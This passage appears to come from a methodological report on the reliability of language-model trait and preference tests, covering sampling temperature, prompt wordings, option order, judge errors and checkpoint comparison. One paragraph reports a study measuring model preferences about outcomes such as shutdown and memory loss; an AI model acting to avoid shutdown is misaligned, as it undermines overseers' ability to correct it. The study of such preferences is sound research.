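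There is good evidence that averaging repeated runs agrees with calculating the average from token probabilities. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, gave 25 models a 300-item questionnaire about typical chatbot behaviour, 30 times each at T = 1. For the seven models that exposed their token probabilities, the average answer over the 30 runs had a mean correlation of 0.999 with the average calculated from the probabilities. The main limitation of the probability method is that many providers don't offer the probabilities, as was the case for the other 18 models.

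In a trait test, direct reading removes the sampling noise but not the deviations from the Bradley-Terry model. If those deviations have a standard deviation of 0.5 in log-odds, one reading for each of the 10,296 pairs leaves an error of about 7 Elo points in a trait's score. The 25,000 sampled choices of the standard test leave an error of about 20 points. Reading every pair in both orders cancels a constant bias towards one position and takes 20,592 queries, which is fewer than the standard test's 25,000.

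### Longer answers

The formula applies when the first token is the answer. If the model reasons first, the temperature affects every token of the reasoning, and the choice is often nearly certain by the end. The probability of the final token then reflects that particular piece of reasoning, which may lead to a different answer from the one the model would usually choose.

Lowering the temperature can reverse which trait the model picks more often. Suppose the model has three ways to begin its reasoning, with probabilities of 40%, 30% and 30% at T = 1. The first always leads to *blunt*, and the other two always lead to *gentle*. The model then picks *gentle* 60% of the time at T = 1, 53% at T = 0.5 and 32% at T = 0.2. At T = 0 it always starts with the most likely opening, so it always picks *blunt*. A test at T = 0 would be perfectly repeatable, but its result would be the choice the model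 makes less often in normal use.

The same problem arises when a judge reads free text, as in *Open Character Training*, because a reply contains hundreds of tokens and none of them is the choice. But there the user message also changes between comparisons, which limits the effect of temperature. Suppose the average gap between *gentle* and *blunt* is 0.5 and the messages shift it with a standard deviation of 1. If we treat the choice as a single draw, the model picks *gentle* in 60% of comparisons at T = 1 and in 69% at T = 0. With one fixed message, the share would rise from 62% to 100%. New comparisons at T = 0 therefore add information if they use new messages, and the share of wins still depends on how strong a preference is relative to the effect of the topic.

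The judge adds error too. Contreras also collected 2,500 free-text replies from the 25 models and had 151 people rate a subset of 300. Single ratings of the same reply agreed only modestly, with an ICC of 0.18 to 0.43 depending on the trait. Model scores, averaged from a median of 37 ratings per model, had a reliability of 0.31 to 0.62. The Spearman-Brown formula would predict at least 0.89 from 37 ratings if replies differed only because the models did. The shortfall suggests that much of the variation came from the prompts and from chance differences between replies from the same model. A judge model at T = 0 would look more consistent than these raters, partly because it would repeat its misreadings.

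Even at T = 0, a model's answers can vary. Computers round the results of their calculations, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and the order may change when a server handles many requests together. These small differences can change which token the model picks when two are almost tied. In a long reply, one different token can change everything that follows.

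### Two hundred films at temperature 0

*Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (Jee and Shaw, 2026) shows how much two runs can differ when the answers are nearly fixed. Jee and Shaw tested whether language models favour films that critics admire or films that sell tickets. They chose 80 films from a critics' list, 80 from a list of box-office successes, and 40 that were on both. They asked eight models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba and Mistral which of two films they preferred, allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer, and set the temperature to 0. Each model made 4,000 comparisons in each of five runs. The format is the same as in a trait test with one-word answers, with films in place of traits.

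To check the consistency of single answers, Jee and Shaw showed each model a sample of pairs ten times each. Depending on the model, an average of 95.9% to 100% of the answers to a pair matched the majority answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 and the two Qwen models never changed an answer in 400 calls. The other five occasionally did, mostly when comparing acclaimed films with similar scores, which is consistent with near-ties causing the changes. Jee and Shaw say random flipping would give 50%, but the majority share of ten fair coin flips averages 62%. All eight models are far above both figures, so the correction makes no difference here.

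The rankings were less stable than the answers. The mean Spearman correlation between two runs ranged from 0.831 to 0.925 across the models. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest correlation, even though it was one of the three models that had answered with perfect consistency. At a correlation of 0.83, nearly one in five pairs of films changes order between runs.

The obvious explanation is that the runs compared different pairs. There are 19,900 possible pairs of films, so a run of 4,000 comparisons covers at most about a fifth of them. Early results also affected which pairs came later, because after a first round of broad coverage, the software matched films with similar scores and then concentrated on the top quarter of the list.

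Option order is a second possible cause, because Jee and Shaw randomised it for every query. Their figures suggest that answers varied more in the main runs than in the check with ten repeats. The fitted scores correctly predicted 68.9% to 83.0% of held-out comparisons. Jee and Shaw report that this is 82% to 90% of the highest accuracy that each model's response consistency allows. For the model with 68.9%, that maximum was therefore at most 0.689 / 0.82 = 84%. It would have been about 96% if the model's answers had been as consistent as in the check. Either the order of the two films changed some answers, or the adaptive pairing picked many close pairs, where a model's answers are most likely to vary. The draw of pairs is probably still the largest cause of the disagreement between runs, but the study doesn't prove it.

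A tester can separate these causes by repeating a few thousand comparisons in three ways. If the pairs, messages and order all stay the same, only random output can change an answer. Swapping the order adds the effect of position, and drawing new pairs adds the remaining causes. When answers are nearly fixed, it's even better to compare every pair instead of drawing pairs at random. The 20,000 comparisons that Jee and Shaw made for each model could have covered every pair once, and 39,800 would have covered both orders. A second run would then give almost the same ranking.

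Jee and Shaw average their final scores over the five runs, which gives a reliability of about 0.96 to 0.98 by the Spearman-Brown formula, far higher than that of a single run. This estimate comes from separate runs of the whole procedure, so the adaptive pairing doesn't inflate it. It also doesn't depend mainly on the contrast between the three groups of films. Group membership explained 27% of the variance in scores, and removing that part reduces the lowest single-run reliability only from 0.83 to roughly 0.78. The main result is much larger than the noise. In direct comparisons, films from the critics' list beat box-office successes 66% to 88% of the time, depending on the model.

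To compare wordings, Jee and Shaw also ran 4,000 comparisons with each of four questions on the larger model from each company: which film the model preferred, which it liked more, which was closer to its taste, and which it would recommend to a general audience. The rankings from the first three questions had mean correlations of 0.843 to 0.884 with each other. Two runs with the same question correlate about as highly, so most of the disagreement between these wordings is run-to-run noise. Even dividing the lowest wording correlation by the highest run-to-run correlation gives a noise-corrected correlation of 0.843 / 0.925 = 0.91.

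The recommendation question gave a very different ranking, with mean correlations of 0.26 to 0.31 with the others. Noise can't explain this, since the corrected correlation is still below 0.4. Jee and Shaw expected the difference and included the question as a contrast, because recommending a film to a general audience isn't the same as preferring it. All five repeats of the main test used the first question, so more repeats would not have revealed the difference.

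At T = 0, the fitted scores also need a different interpretation. If the Bradley-Terry model gives *The Godfather* a 70% chance against another film, the language model will usually still give the same answer every time it compares the two. The 70% is the expected share of wins across many different pairs with the same gap in scores. The usual standard errors may also be too large, since they treat every comparison as a weighted coin flip. Jee and Shaw found cycles in 3.8% to 12.7% of triples, compared with 16.1% to 19.9% in data simulated from the fitted scores, so the real choices were more orderly than the Bradley-Terry model assumes.

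### Repeated questionnaires

Other studies of repeated runs have used questionnaires instead of forced choices. The model rates one statement at a time, usually on a scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and the researcher averages the ratings. The reliability coefficients from these studies don't carry over to forced choices, but they show how averaging unstable single answers can produce stable scores.

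Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, gave 45 human questionnaires to 50 models at temperature 1. Three items happened to appear twice with exactly the same prompt. In 139 cases a model gave a valid answer both times, and the two answers matched in 70.5% of them. A model choosing between two options would match at about this rate if it picked the more likely one 82% of the time. The correlation between the first and second answers was 0.55, but three items are too few for a precise estimate.

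Averages over many items were much more reliable. Another 35 items appeared in two different questionnaires with the same answer scale. When Plisiecki and colleagues averaged each model's answers over all 35, the averages from the two questionnaires correlated at 0.915. The Spearman-Brown formula gives a higher value, 0.98, for 35 repeats of one item with a reliability of 0.55. The lower value is plausible because averaging 35 different items also cancelled out some of the true differences between models, and because the instructions could differ between questionnaires. In Contreras's study, where each of five scores combined 10 to 29 items, the correlation across runs was at least 0.965.

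Averaging over runs works the same way. In *PTCBENCH*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) measured the Big Five personality traits in four models and two agent frameworks, which are programs that let a model plan and carry out tasks. They averaged five trials for each system. If one trial had a reliability of 0.67, for example, the average of five would have a reliability of 0.91. The number of trials matters more here than the number of items, because the software kept a history of earlier answers within each trial. Those answers could influence later ones, so the answers within a trial weren't independent measurements.

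A retest coefficient also depends on what the scores are meant to distinguish. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, asked models to answer a workplace survey in the role of real Lithuanian employees, using details such as age, education and job. For 31 models, they repeated the survey 20 times with the same 30 profiles. The one-way ICC ranged from 0.52 for DeepSeek 3.2 to 0.93 for GPT-5.4 and three others, with a median of 0.87. This coefficient measures how consistently a model reproduces differences between employees, so it doesn't show how stable the model's own traits are.

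Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė report that 23 of the 31 models reached or exceeded the published human value of 0.78, and conclude that most models are at least as reliable as a person who takes the survey again. This comparison favors the models, because people retake a survey after some time has passed and their attitudes may really have changed, whereas a model can answer again at once without having changed. The models are also difficult to compare with each other, because they didn't all run at the same temperature. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė requested 0.7, but Claude Opus 4.7 no longer accepts the setting, and their software left the GPT-5 models at the provider's default.

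Their repeats are most useful as a measure of noise for judging other changes. The average answer to an item moved by 0.05 points between two repeats, but by 0.26 points, about five times as much, when they gave the survey in English instead of Lithuanian. They used the same approach to test whether more reasoning before the answer changes the results. In a sample of 100 profiles, noise alone produced an average standardised difference of about 0.09. Switching from minimal to high reasoning produced a difference of 0.37 for GPT-5.4 and 0.31 for Claude Opus 4.7, but 0.16 or 0.17 for three of the other four models.

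Refusals and retries can distort the results of repeated runs. In a questionnaire study, Shao and colleagues resubmitted an item up to four times if the model refused or gave an unusable answer, and kept the first valid answer. If a model refuses an item 80% of the time, this rule still produces an answer in 67% of runs, and a reader of the final data can't tell that the model usually refuses. Even with the retries, 13% of the items went unanswered. A forced-choice test needs a similar rule for models that decline to choose, and the tester should publish the first-attempt refusal rate.

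Repeats are also usually run at around the same time. Shao and colleagues ran all the repeats of their main prompt between 10 and 17 April 2026 and tested a second prompt from 25 to 28 June. They acknowledge that any difference between the two prompts' results may partly reflect changes that providers made to the models in between. A few more runs of the first prompt in June would have separated the two effects.

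Scores that hardly vary between repeated runs can still change a lot when the prompt describes a situation. Yu and colleagues found very little variation between trials without such a description. They then told the models about a place or a recent event in their lives and gave them the questionnaire again. When told about a divorce, GPT-4o-mini scored 10.3 points lower on extraversion and 11.6 points higher on neuroticism, on scales with a maximum of 60. Being told about a location usually lowered its conscientiousness score by only about 2 points, but several locations lowered it by nearly 20 when the model ran inside the agent framework AutoGen.

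Contreras found something similar when changing the question format. The questionnaire contained both statements to rate and short scenarios with four possible responses, written to measure the same tendencies. If both formats measured the same thing, they should have ranked the 25 models similarly. But the average correlation between the two rankings was −0.07, even though the scores from the rated statements were almost identical from run to run.

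## Wording, option order and the number of paraphrases

Suppose the instruction "pick the trait that suits you best" raises *elegant*'s rating by 40 Elo points compared with other paraphrases. Every run with this instruction includes that 40-point increase, however many comparisons the tester makes.

Whether the 40 points count as error depends on the claim. If a developer only wants to know how the model responds to that one instruction, the 40 points are part of the true score. But a claim such as "this model prefers elegant traits" covers any reasonable instruction, so the 40 points count as error, and the claim needs support from a test with several wordings.

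### How many wordings to use

Generalizability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in a 1972 book, divides the error in a score by source. Each part shrinks only if the tester samples more of that source. For a model that chooses traits under k wordings,

reliability = V(trait) / (V(trait) + V(trait × wording) / k + V(choice)).

- V(trait) is the variance of the traits' true scores, averaged over all the wordings that the tester would accept.
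- V(trait × wording) is the variance of shifts like the 40 points for *elegant*, which affect particular traits under particular wordings.
- V(choice) is the noise from the limited number of comparisons, roughly 4/n for n comparisons per trait in total.

The formula has no term for a wording that raises every trait's score at once, because in a forced choice every win for one trait is a loss for another.

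For example, if V(trait) = 0.25 and V(trait × wording) = 0.05, in squared log-odds, the standard deviation is 87 Elo points for the true scores and 39 for the wording shifts. With 350 comparisons per trait, about as many as in the test by Maiya and colleagues, V(choice) is 0.011.

| Wordings | Comparisons per trait, in total | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 350 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 3,500 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 350 | 0.90 |
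| 5 | 350 | 0.92 |
| 20 | 350 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 3,500 | 0.96 |

With one wording, ten times as much data raises the reliability only from 0.80 to 0.83, and no amount of data can raise it above 0.25 / 0.30 = 0.83. Spreading the original 350 comparisons over five wordings, 70 for each, gives a reliability of 0.92. The single-wording test has a test-retest correlation of 0.96, so repeating it won't reveal the problem.

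Solving the formula for k gives the number of wordings for a target reliability R:

k = V(trait × wording) / (V(trait) × (1 − R) / R − V(choice)).

Reaching a reliability of 0.90 takes about three wordings. Reaching 0.95 takes 29 wordings with 350 comparisons per trait but only seven with 700, because after the first few wordings most of the remaining error is choice noise.

Error bars from a single wording are also too narrow, and collecting more comparisons with that wording makes the problem worse. In the example, a nominal 95% interval based on 350 comparisons contains a trait's average score over all wordings only 60% of the time. With 3,500 comparisons, the interval is much shorter but still centred on the score for that one wording, so it contains the average only 23% of the time.

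### Estimating the variances from a pilot

The variances in the example are invented, so a tester needs a pilot to find the real ones. The tester runs the same traits under each of m wordings, fits the scores separately for each wording, and puts them in a table with a row for each trait and a column for each wording. The quantities MT and ME from the intraclass correlation then give

V(trait) = (MT − ME) / m

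V(trait × wording) = ME − mean squared standard error of one score in the table.

For example, with three wordings and 117 comparisons per trait in each, the squared standard error for each wording is 4/117 = 0.034. If MT is 0.834 and ME is 0.084, the estimates are (0.834 − 0.084)/3 = 0.25 and 0.084 − 0.034 = 0.05. If the Bradley-Terry standard errors are in doubt, as they are at temperature 0, the tester can run each wording twice, with new pairs and messages each time, and use the disagreement between the two runs instead.

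The precision of these estimates depends on whether the wording shifts of different traits are related. If they are unrelated, 144 traits and three wordings provide 143 × 2 = 286 degrees of freedom, and a 95% interval for V(trait × wording) runs from about 0.04 to 0.06. But a wording might push all the warm traits up and all the cold ones down. In the extreme case, three wordings provide only three values of a single quantity, which leaves two degrees of freedom. Even without choice noise, the interval then runs from 0.014 to about 2, and the predicted reliability of a test with five wordings could be anywhere from 0.38 to 0.95.

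Ten wordings with 35 comparisons per trait each require about as many comparisons as three wordings with 117. Using ten wordings estimates V(trait × wording) about as precisely as using three if the shifts are unrelated, and far more precisely if they are related, in which case the interval runs from 0.02 to 0.17. A pilot should therefore use many wordings with few comparisons on each. This matters even more for a model ranking, because five models and three wordings provide only eight degrees of freedom even if all the shifts are unrelated.

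### Measured variances in other tests

No published study seems to have estimated these variances for a trait ranking, but several have done so for other tests of language models. The most complete analysis is *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026). In one experiment, three judge models rated the safety of 141 replies from AILuminate, a safety benchmark, using up to five versions of the judging prompt and up to eight repeats. Messing calculated how much each source contributed to the error in the overall safety rate. Differences in the judges' average strictness contributed 43.8% of that error, and disagreements between judges about particular replies contributed another 16.7%. Rewording the judging prompt contributed less than 0.5% through its average effect across judges, and a further 12.4% because it affected some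 judges differently from others.

These percentages don't carry over to trait choices, because the largest source in Messing's analysis has no equivalent there. A strict judge lowers every model's safety rate, but a judge in a trait test has to name one of two traits as the winner. A trait test can still use Messing's method, which is to run a small pilot and then project the standard error for each possible design. For AILuminate, Messing projected that three prompts and three judges would nearly halve the standard error at nine times the cost of one prompt and one judge. All five prompts with eight repeats would reduce it by only another 5%, at 120 times the original cost.

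Two studies of MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, seem to contradict each other. Messing attributed only 2.7% of the error to wording, and accuracy ranged from 83.9% to 85.3% across four wordings. But Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, attributed more than half of the variance on the same exam to changes in the prompt. They tested eight models on six multiple-choice benchmarks and divided the variance of right and wrong answers between the question and the form of the prompt.

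Several differences in method can explain the gap. Messing analysed the average over all questions, while Romanou and colleagues analysed single answers. If a rewording turns some right answers wrong and about as many wrong answers right, it adds a lot of variance to single answers and almost none to the average. Romanou and colleagues ran each prompt only once, so, as they point out, their figure includes random variation between runs and is an upper limit. Their changes also included typos, extra spaces and stray quotation marks. Typos and similar changes to words lowered the models' accuracy by 6.5 to 9.4 percentage points, while paraphrases lowered it by at most 1.2 points for seven of the eight models and by 5.7 points for GPT-5.

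For a trait ranking, Messing's kind of analysis is closer to what the tester needs. A paraphrase that flips a fifth of all single choices at random has little effect on the order of the traits, but one that consistently favours *elegant* distorts it. Romanou and colleagues found that a single change altered the order of six open models in 63% of cases. That figure calls for some caution, since two nearly tied models can swap places after a very small change. The average rank correlation with the original order was 0.87 to 0.91 for split words or added spaces around punctuation, and 0.63 to 0.67 for added quotation marks or newlines.

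Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured the benefit of repetition by giving 16 models 99 programming problems, with two prompts and five runs for each. The intraclass correlation between runs on the same problem ranged from 0.59 to 0.95, because about 80% of the problems were solved either every time or never. Even unlimited repeats would therefore have shortened the confidence intervals by at most 14% for the median model and 23% for the model that varied most. These correlations describe repeats of one prompt, not different wordings, and the study was too small to detect prompt effects below about five percentage points. But the same reasoning applies to traits. In the earlier example, unlimited comparisons with one wording would reduce the error variance from 0.061 to 0.050 and shorten the interval by only 10%.

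Zhou and colleagues also give a formula for the best number of repeats when new problems cost money. Adapted to a trait test, it gives the best number of comparisons per trait under each wording:

√((4 / V(trait × wording)) × (cost of one wording / cost of one comparison per trait)).

If writing and checking a wording uses as much of the budget as 1,000 comparisons, the best number of comparisons is about 33 per trait. A budget equal to 25,200 comparisons then covers seven wordings, though five would give almost the same reliability.

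The evidence on preferences themselves is mixed. Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, report that models have strong, reproducible preferences, but that seemingly unimportant changes to the question can radically alter them. Huang and Diggans (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, studied choices of flights, restaurants and products in nine open models, and found that the results depended more on the model than on the wording. Both findings can be true, because a wording effect can be small compared with the differences between models and still be large enough to reorder one model's traits. In the film study, three similar questions gave rankings that differed by little more than the noise between runs, which suggests that V(trait × wording) can also be small.

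### Paraphrases and different questions

The formula assumes that all wordings are versions of the same question. Messing requires them to keep the same task, content, answer format, amount of reasoning and scoring method. One of the MMLU prompts broke this rule by leaving out the instruction to answer with a letter, so the software cut off many replies. Including that prompt and marking those replies as wrong would have raised the share of error due to wording from 2.7% to 70%.

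Prompts that give different instructions can also account for a large share of the variance without any such fault. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models for uses of a plastic bottle, with ten prompts and 100 replies to each. The prompts explained 36% of the variance in how original the ideas were but only 4% of the variance in their number. Some of the prompts were minor rewordings, but others assigned a creative persona or told the model to avoid obvious ideas. The 36% is therefore mostly evidence that models follow instructions, and entering it in the formula as V(trait × wording) would be a mistake.

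Checking whether two instructions are equivalent is harder for traits than for exam questions. Romanou and colleagues could define a harmless change as one that keeps the correct answer the same and removes no necessary information, but a choice between *gentle* and *blunt* has no correct answer, so people have to compare the meanings of the instructions. For *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024) read all of their English paraphrases of questions about topics such as euthanasia. Among 657 questions on controversial topics, they found and removed three that changed the meaning. In one pair, one version asked whether the government "should" provide a path to citizenship, and the other asked whether doing so was the government's "responsibility". After this check, large models were about as consistent across paraphrases as people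 were, or more so.

Similarity scores from software aren't enough to show that a paraphrase keeps a prompt's meaning. Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested paraphrases of prompts for judge models. Their prompts had an average similarity of 0.93 on an automatic measure, and human raters gave the pairs 76 out of 100 for asking for the same task. But one prompt asks whether a reply is "understandable", while its paraphrase asks whether the reply is "clear and easy to comprehend", which is a stricter standard because a dense paragraph can be understandable without being easy to comprehend.

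For trait tests, the most common mistake is probably to change who or what the question is about. *The Assistant's Ideal Self* (2026) asks models which of two attributes a future update should improve, with one version about "you" and another about "an AI assistant". A model could reasonably answer the two differently. Asking a model to choose a trait "randomly" or to recommend a film to others also changes the question. So does adding an option. When Mahajan and colleagues allowed neutral answers in the concrete dilemmas as well as in the abstract questions, the correlation between the two value rankings fell to around zero or below for many models. Results from these variants are useful, but the tester should report them separately and not average them.

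Testers should decide which wordings are equivalent before looking at any rankings, preferably with the help of people who haven't seen the results. Dropping a wording because its ranking disagrees with the others makes the test look more reliable than it is. Choosing a wording by its result is worse. In the earlier example, a developer who tries ten wordings with 350 comparisons per trait each and reports only the one that gives *gentle* the highest score would raise that score by about 66 Elo points on average. Messing calculated a similar effect for Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard of models. With one judge and one prompt, a developer who submitted 27 equally good versions of a model and published only the best would gain 56 Elo points on average. Averaging over three judges and five prompts reduced the gain to 32 points.

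### Option order

A model that favours the first option gives an advantage to whichever trait comes first. If h is the size of this preference in log-odds, the log-odds of picking A over B are a − b + h when A comes first and a − b − h when it comes second. Counterbalancing means presenting every pair equally often in both orders, so neither trait has an advantage.

Counterbalancing protects the order of the traits, but the size of the preferences still depends on how the tester combines the two orders. Take the earlier example of a model that prefers *gentle* to *blunt* by 0.5 in log-odds, or 87 Elo points, and leans towards the first option by 200 points:

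| Method | Apparent share for *gentle* | Apparent gap, in Elo points |
|---|---|---|
| *gentle* always first | 84% | 287 |
| Average of both orders | 59% | 64 |
| Only cases where both orders give the same winner | 73% | 174 |
| Fitted position term | 62% | 87 |

Averaging the two orders makes the preference look weaker than it is, and the effect grows with the lean toward one position. Keeping only the cases where both orders agree makes the preference look stronger than it is. The odds of *gentle* winning both times, relative to *blunt*, are exp(a − b + h) × exp(a − b − h) = exp(2 × (a − b)), where a and b are their scores and h is the lean, so the estimated gap doubles however strong the lean is. The best solution is to add h to the Bradley-Terry model and estimate it along with the scores, which adds one parameter for the whole data set.

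*STONIC* and *The Assistant's Ideal Self* use the two imperfect methods. *The Assistant's Ideal Self* counts a pair as a tie if swapping the order changes the winner, which is equivalent to averaging. Qwen 3.8-27B changed its winner on 43.8% of the swaps. If an attribute tied that often and won all its other comparisons, its win rate would be only 78%. The paper acknowledges that order-sensitive models get scores closer to 50% and wider intervals. A reader who compares Qwen with a less order-sensitive model could therefore mistake Qwen's position bias for weak preferences.

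*STONIC* (2026), a study of how to measure the values of language models, tested whether models prefer their own earlier answers to alternatives that the researchers supplied. Its coefficient for this preference counts a choice only if the model picks the same answer after the two options are swapped. This keeps position bias from being mistaken for a preference, but it also removes the cases in which the preference was weak. *STONIC* found a significant position effect in all 18 cases that qualified for the analysis, ten towards option A and eight away from it. The effects ranged from −0.114 to 0.157, with a median of 0.022. The median is small mainly because effects in opposite directions cancel, so it understates how much position can affect a single model.

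A fitted position term assumes that position bias is the same for every pair, but a model may follow its preference when it has a strong one and fall back on position when it doesn't. *Fragile Preferences* (2025) therefore sorts pairs into robust, fragile and indifferent ones, and reports that order can make models pick a strictly worse option. A model may also favour the label "A" rather than the first position, so the tester has to vary the labels independently of the order to separate the two effects.

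Correcting for a strong lean doesn't restore lost information. If h is 3, *gentle* wins 97% of the time when it comes first and 8% when it comes second. Most of these answers reflect position, and the tester needs nearly five times as many comparisons as with no lean to get the same precision. Moore and colleagues found an order bias in most of the smaller models they tested but not in the large ones, so tests of models with 4 to 8 billion parameters could need many more comparisons.

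### When counterbalancing hides a fixed answer

If a model always picks the first option, every pair in a counterbalanced test comes out at exactly 50%. A model that weighs both traits and favors neither gives the same result. In *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, Won, Jang and Kim (2026) gave nine models 18 Korean-language dilemmas about workplace decisions and values, and collected 40 one-letter answers per dilemma from each model, 20 in each order. On one dilemma, Claude Opus 4.8 answered B all 40 times, so its average was 50% even though its answer never changed with the content.

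Won and colleagues call an item position-locked if the majority answer has the same letter in both orders. This can also happen by chance. With 20 answers in each order, a model that picks A or B at random has an even split 17.6% of the time and a majority for A 41.2% of the time. It would therefore be locked on 2 × 0.412² = 34% of items, or about six of the 18 dilemmas. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was locked on all 18 and Opus on 11, both clearly more than chance would explain. Claude Sonnet 5 was locked on nine, which isn't clearly above the expected six.

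Won and colleagues also measured how far each model's choices were from 50% on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. When they switched from Anthropic's subscription software to direct access to the model, the value for Opus rose from 0.34 to 0.66, and the number of locked dilemmas fell from 11 to seven. Allowing the model to reason before answering reduced the locked dilemmas to four but barely changed the value, which was 0.64. For DeepSeek, changing the software and allowing reasoning together raised the value from 0.06 to 0.63. Won and colleagues conclude only that the earlier values can't be evidence of neutrality, not that the later ones are the models' true preferences. This conclusion is fair and would hold even if the 18 dilemmas were unusual. The correlation of −0.986 between locking and distance from 50% is weaker evidence because, as they say, a locked item has to be close to 50% by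 definition.

A trait test can include the same check. The standard design has only 2.4 comparisons per pair, so the tester has to select some pairs and run them more often. For example, running 50 pairs 20 times in each order takes 2,000 comparisons. If the model favours the same position in both orders for more than about 47% of the pairs, chance is an unlikely explanation. The tester should publish this percentage next to any claim that a model has weak preferences. If the percentage is high, collecting more answers in the same format won't help, but allowing the model to reason or reading the token probabilities might.

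### Errors by the judge

When a judge reads the replies, its mistakes add to the model's own variation. Suppose the judge names the wrong trait in a share e of comparisons, at random. A trait that the model really picks with probability P then appears to win with probability

P' = e + (1 − 2e) × P.

This moves every result towards 50%. With e = 10%, a gap of 50 Elo points looks like 40, and a gap of 400 looks like 272. No trait can appear to win more than 90% of the time, however strongly the model prefers it. If the error rate is the same for all pairs, the order of the traits stays correct, but for near-even choices the tester needs 1 / (1 − 2e)² = 1.6 times as many comparisons for the same reliability, or 2.8 times as many with e = 20%. If e is known because human readers have checked a sample of the judgements, the tester can solve the formula for P, which gives P = (P' − e) / (1 − 2e).

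A judge that makes the same mistake every time is more dangerous. Suppose a judge over-recognises some traits and under-recognises others, and these shifts have a variance of 0.10 in log-odds. With V(trait) = 0.25, 350 comparisons per trait and no wording effects, reliability across repeats with this judge rises from 0.956 to 0.968, because the judge's errors spread the scores further apart and are the same in every repeat. But the correlation between the measured and correct scores falls from 0.98 to 0.83.

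Paraphrasing the judge's instructions also changes its ratings. Subasic and colleagues tested five judge models on 12 data sets with five versions of each judging prompt. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.89 across five runs with an identical prompt, but averaged 0.40 across the paraphrases in their main table (their text also gives 0.24). People who rated with the same paraphrased instructions had a kappa of 0.80. The models' agreement across paraphrases was highest for judging whether an answer was faithful to a source (0.69), and lowest for the overall quality of replies in a dialogue (0.26) and the quality of open-ended answers (0.28).

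For trait tests, these figures probably overstate the problem. Most of the judges gave ratings on a scale, and a paraphrase that makes a judge one point stricter on every reply lowers kappa without changing how it ranks the replies. General strictness has no effect when a judge chooses between two traits. Some of the paraphrases also changed the standard, as with "understandable". But recognising *mystical* in a reply about a spreadsheet is closer to judging open-ended quality than to checking an answer against a source, so one judging prompt may not be enough.

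The reliability formula can include judges by adding V(trait × judge) / j to the denominator, where j is the number of judges. If that variance is 0.10 and the model's instruction has five wordings, reliability is 0.67 with one judge and 0.82 with three. All three judges can read the same 25,000 replies, so adding judges doesn't require generating more. The calculation assumes that the judges' biases are unrelated, because averaging can't remove a bias that all three share.

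## Telling a real difference between models or checkpoints from noise

Two checkpoints will always get somewhat different trait rankings, because even two tests of the same checkpoint do. The baseline for comparing them is therefore the correlation between two runs of one checkpoint, not 1. In the film study, two runs of the same model had a correlation as low as 0.83, so two models that correlated at 0.83 on that test could have had identical preferences.

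The tester can get this baseline by running each checkpoint twice. Suppose the two runs of the old checkpoint correlate at 0.93, the two runs of the new one at 0.91, and an old run with a new run at 0.86 on average. Dividing 0.86 by √(0.93 × 0.91) gives 0.93, which estimates how strongly the two rankings would correlate without noise. If old and new runs had correlated at 0.95, the result would have been 1.03. Values slightly above 1 can occur by chance and mean the data contain no evidence of a difference.

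The repeats have to vary the same things as the comparison between checkpoints. If both checkpoints get the same pairs and user messages, the repeats have to use them too. Repeats with new pairs agree less with each other, so a real change could look like noise.

Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, asked eight models about 15 outcomes, such as shutdown and memory loss, in five question formats. In a balanced subset of the models, 87.6% of the variance that distinguished one model from another depended on the format. Noise can make this share positive even if the format has no effect, so Hung simulated data without a format effect as a baseline. The share stayed below 36.5% in 95% of the simulations, far less than the 87.6% in the real data.

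Two of Hung's models, Llama 3.1 70B and Hermes 3, share the same base weights and differ only in later training. Across 15 outcomes, their preferences correlated at 0.05, with a 95% interval of about −0.47 to 0.55. Hung's variance estimates imply that repeating the same five formats on one model would give a correlation of about 0.84, so the two models seem to answer these prompts differently. These results can't establish whether their preferences differ in general, because the reliability across formats was only 0.348, and after correcting for that, the interval includes every possible correlation.

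### Pairing the comparisons

The best design gives both checkpoints the same comparisons, with identical traits, option order, instruction and user message. Anything that shifts a trait's score equally in both checkpoints then cancels when the tester subtracts one score from the other.

In the earlier examples, random choice left an error of 18.6 Elo points in each trait's score, using only 20 user messages contributed an error of 22, and using a single wording contributed 39. If each checkpoint gets its own messages and its own wording, the error in a trait's change is 69 points. Giving both checkpoints the same messages and wording lowers it to 26 points if these affect both checkpoints identically, and to 39 points if their effects correlate at 0.8. A general claim still requires several wordings, and both checkpoints should get all of them.

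For a single trait, the tester can count the comparisons in which the checkpoints disagreed. Suppose *gentle* appears in 347 matched comparisons. Only the old checkpoint picked it in 60 of them, and only the new one in 90. The test statistic is

z = (90 − 60) / √(90 + 60) = 2.45,

which is above the usual threshold of 1.96. Statisticians call this McNemar's test. Treating the two sets of answers as unrelated would give 2.36, so pairing helps only a little here. It helps much more when a model answers consistently, as at temperature 0. If the checkpoints had disagreed in only 50 comparisons, 10 one way and 40 the other, the net change would be the same but z would be 4.2.

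A permutation test can check whether two checkpoints differ across the whole ranking. For each matched comparison, the tester flips a coin and, on heads, swaps the two checkpoints' answers. The tester then refits both sets of scores and records their correlation and the largest change in any trait. Repeating this a few thousand times gives the range of values to expect for both numbers if the checkpoints don't differ. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a correlation as low as the real one, the checkpoints probably do differ. When several comparisons share a user message, the tester has to swap their answers together, for the same reason that a bootstrap should resample whole messages.

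### One trait or all 144

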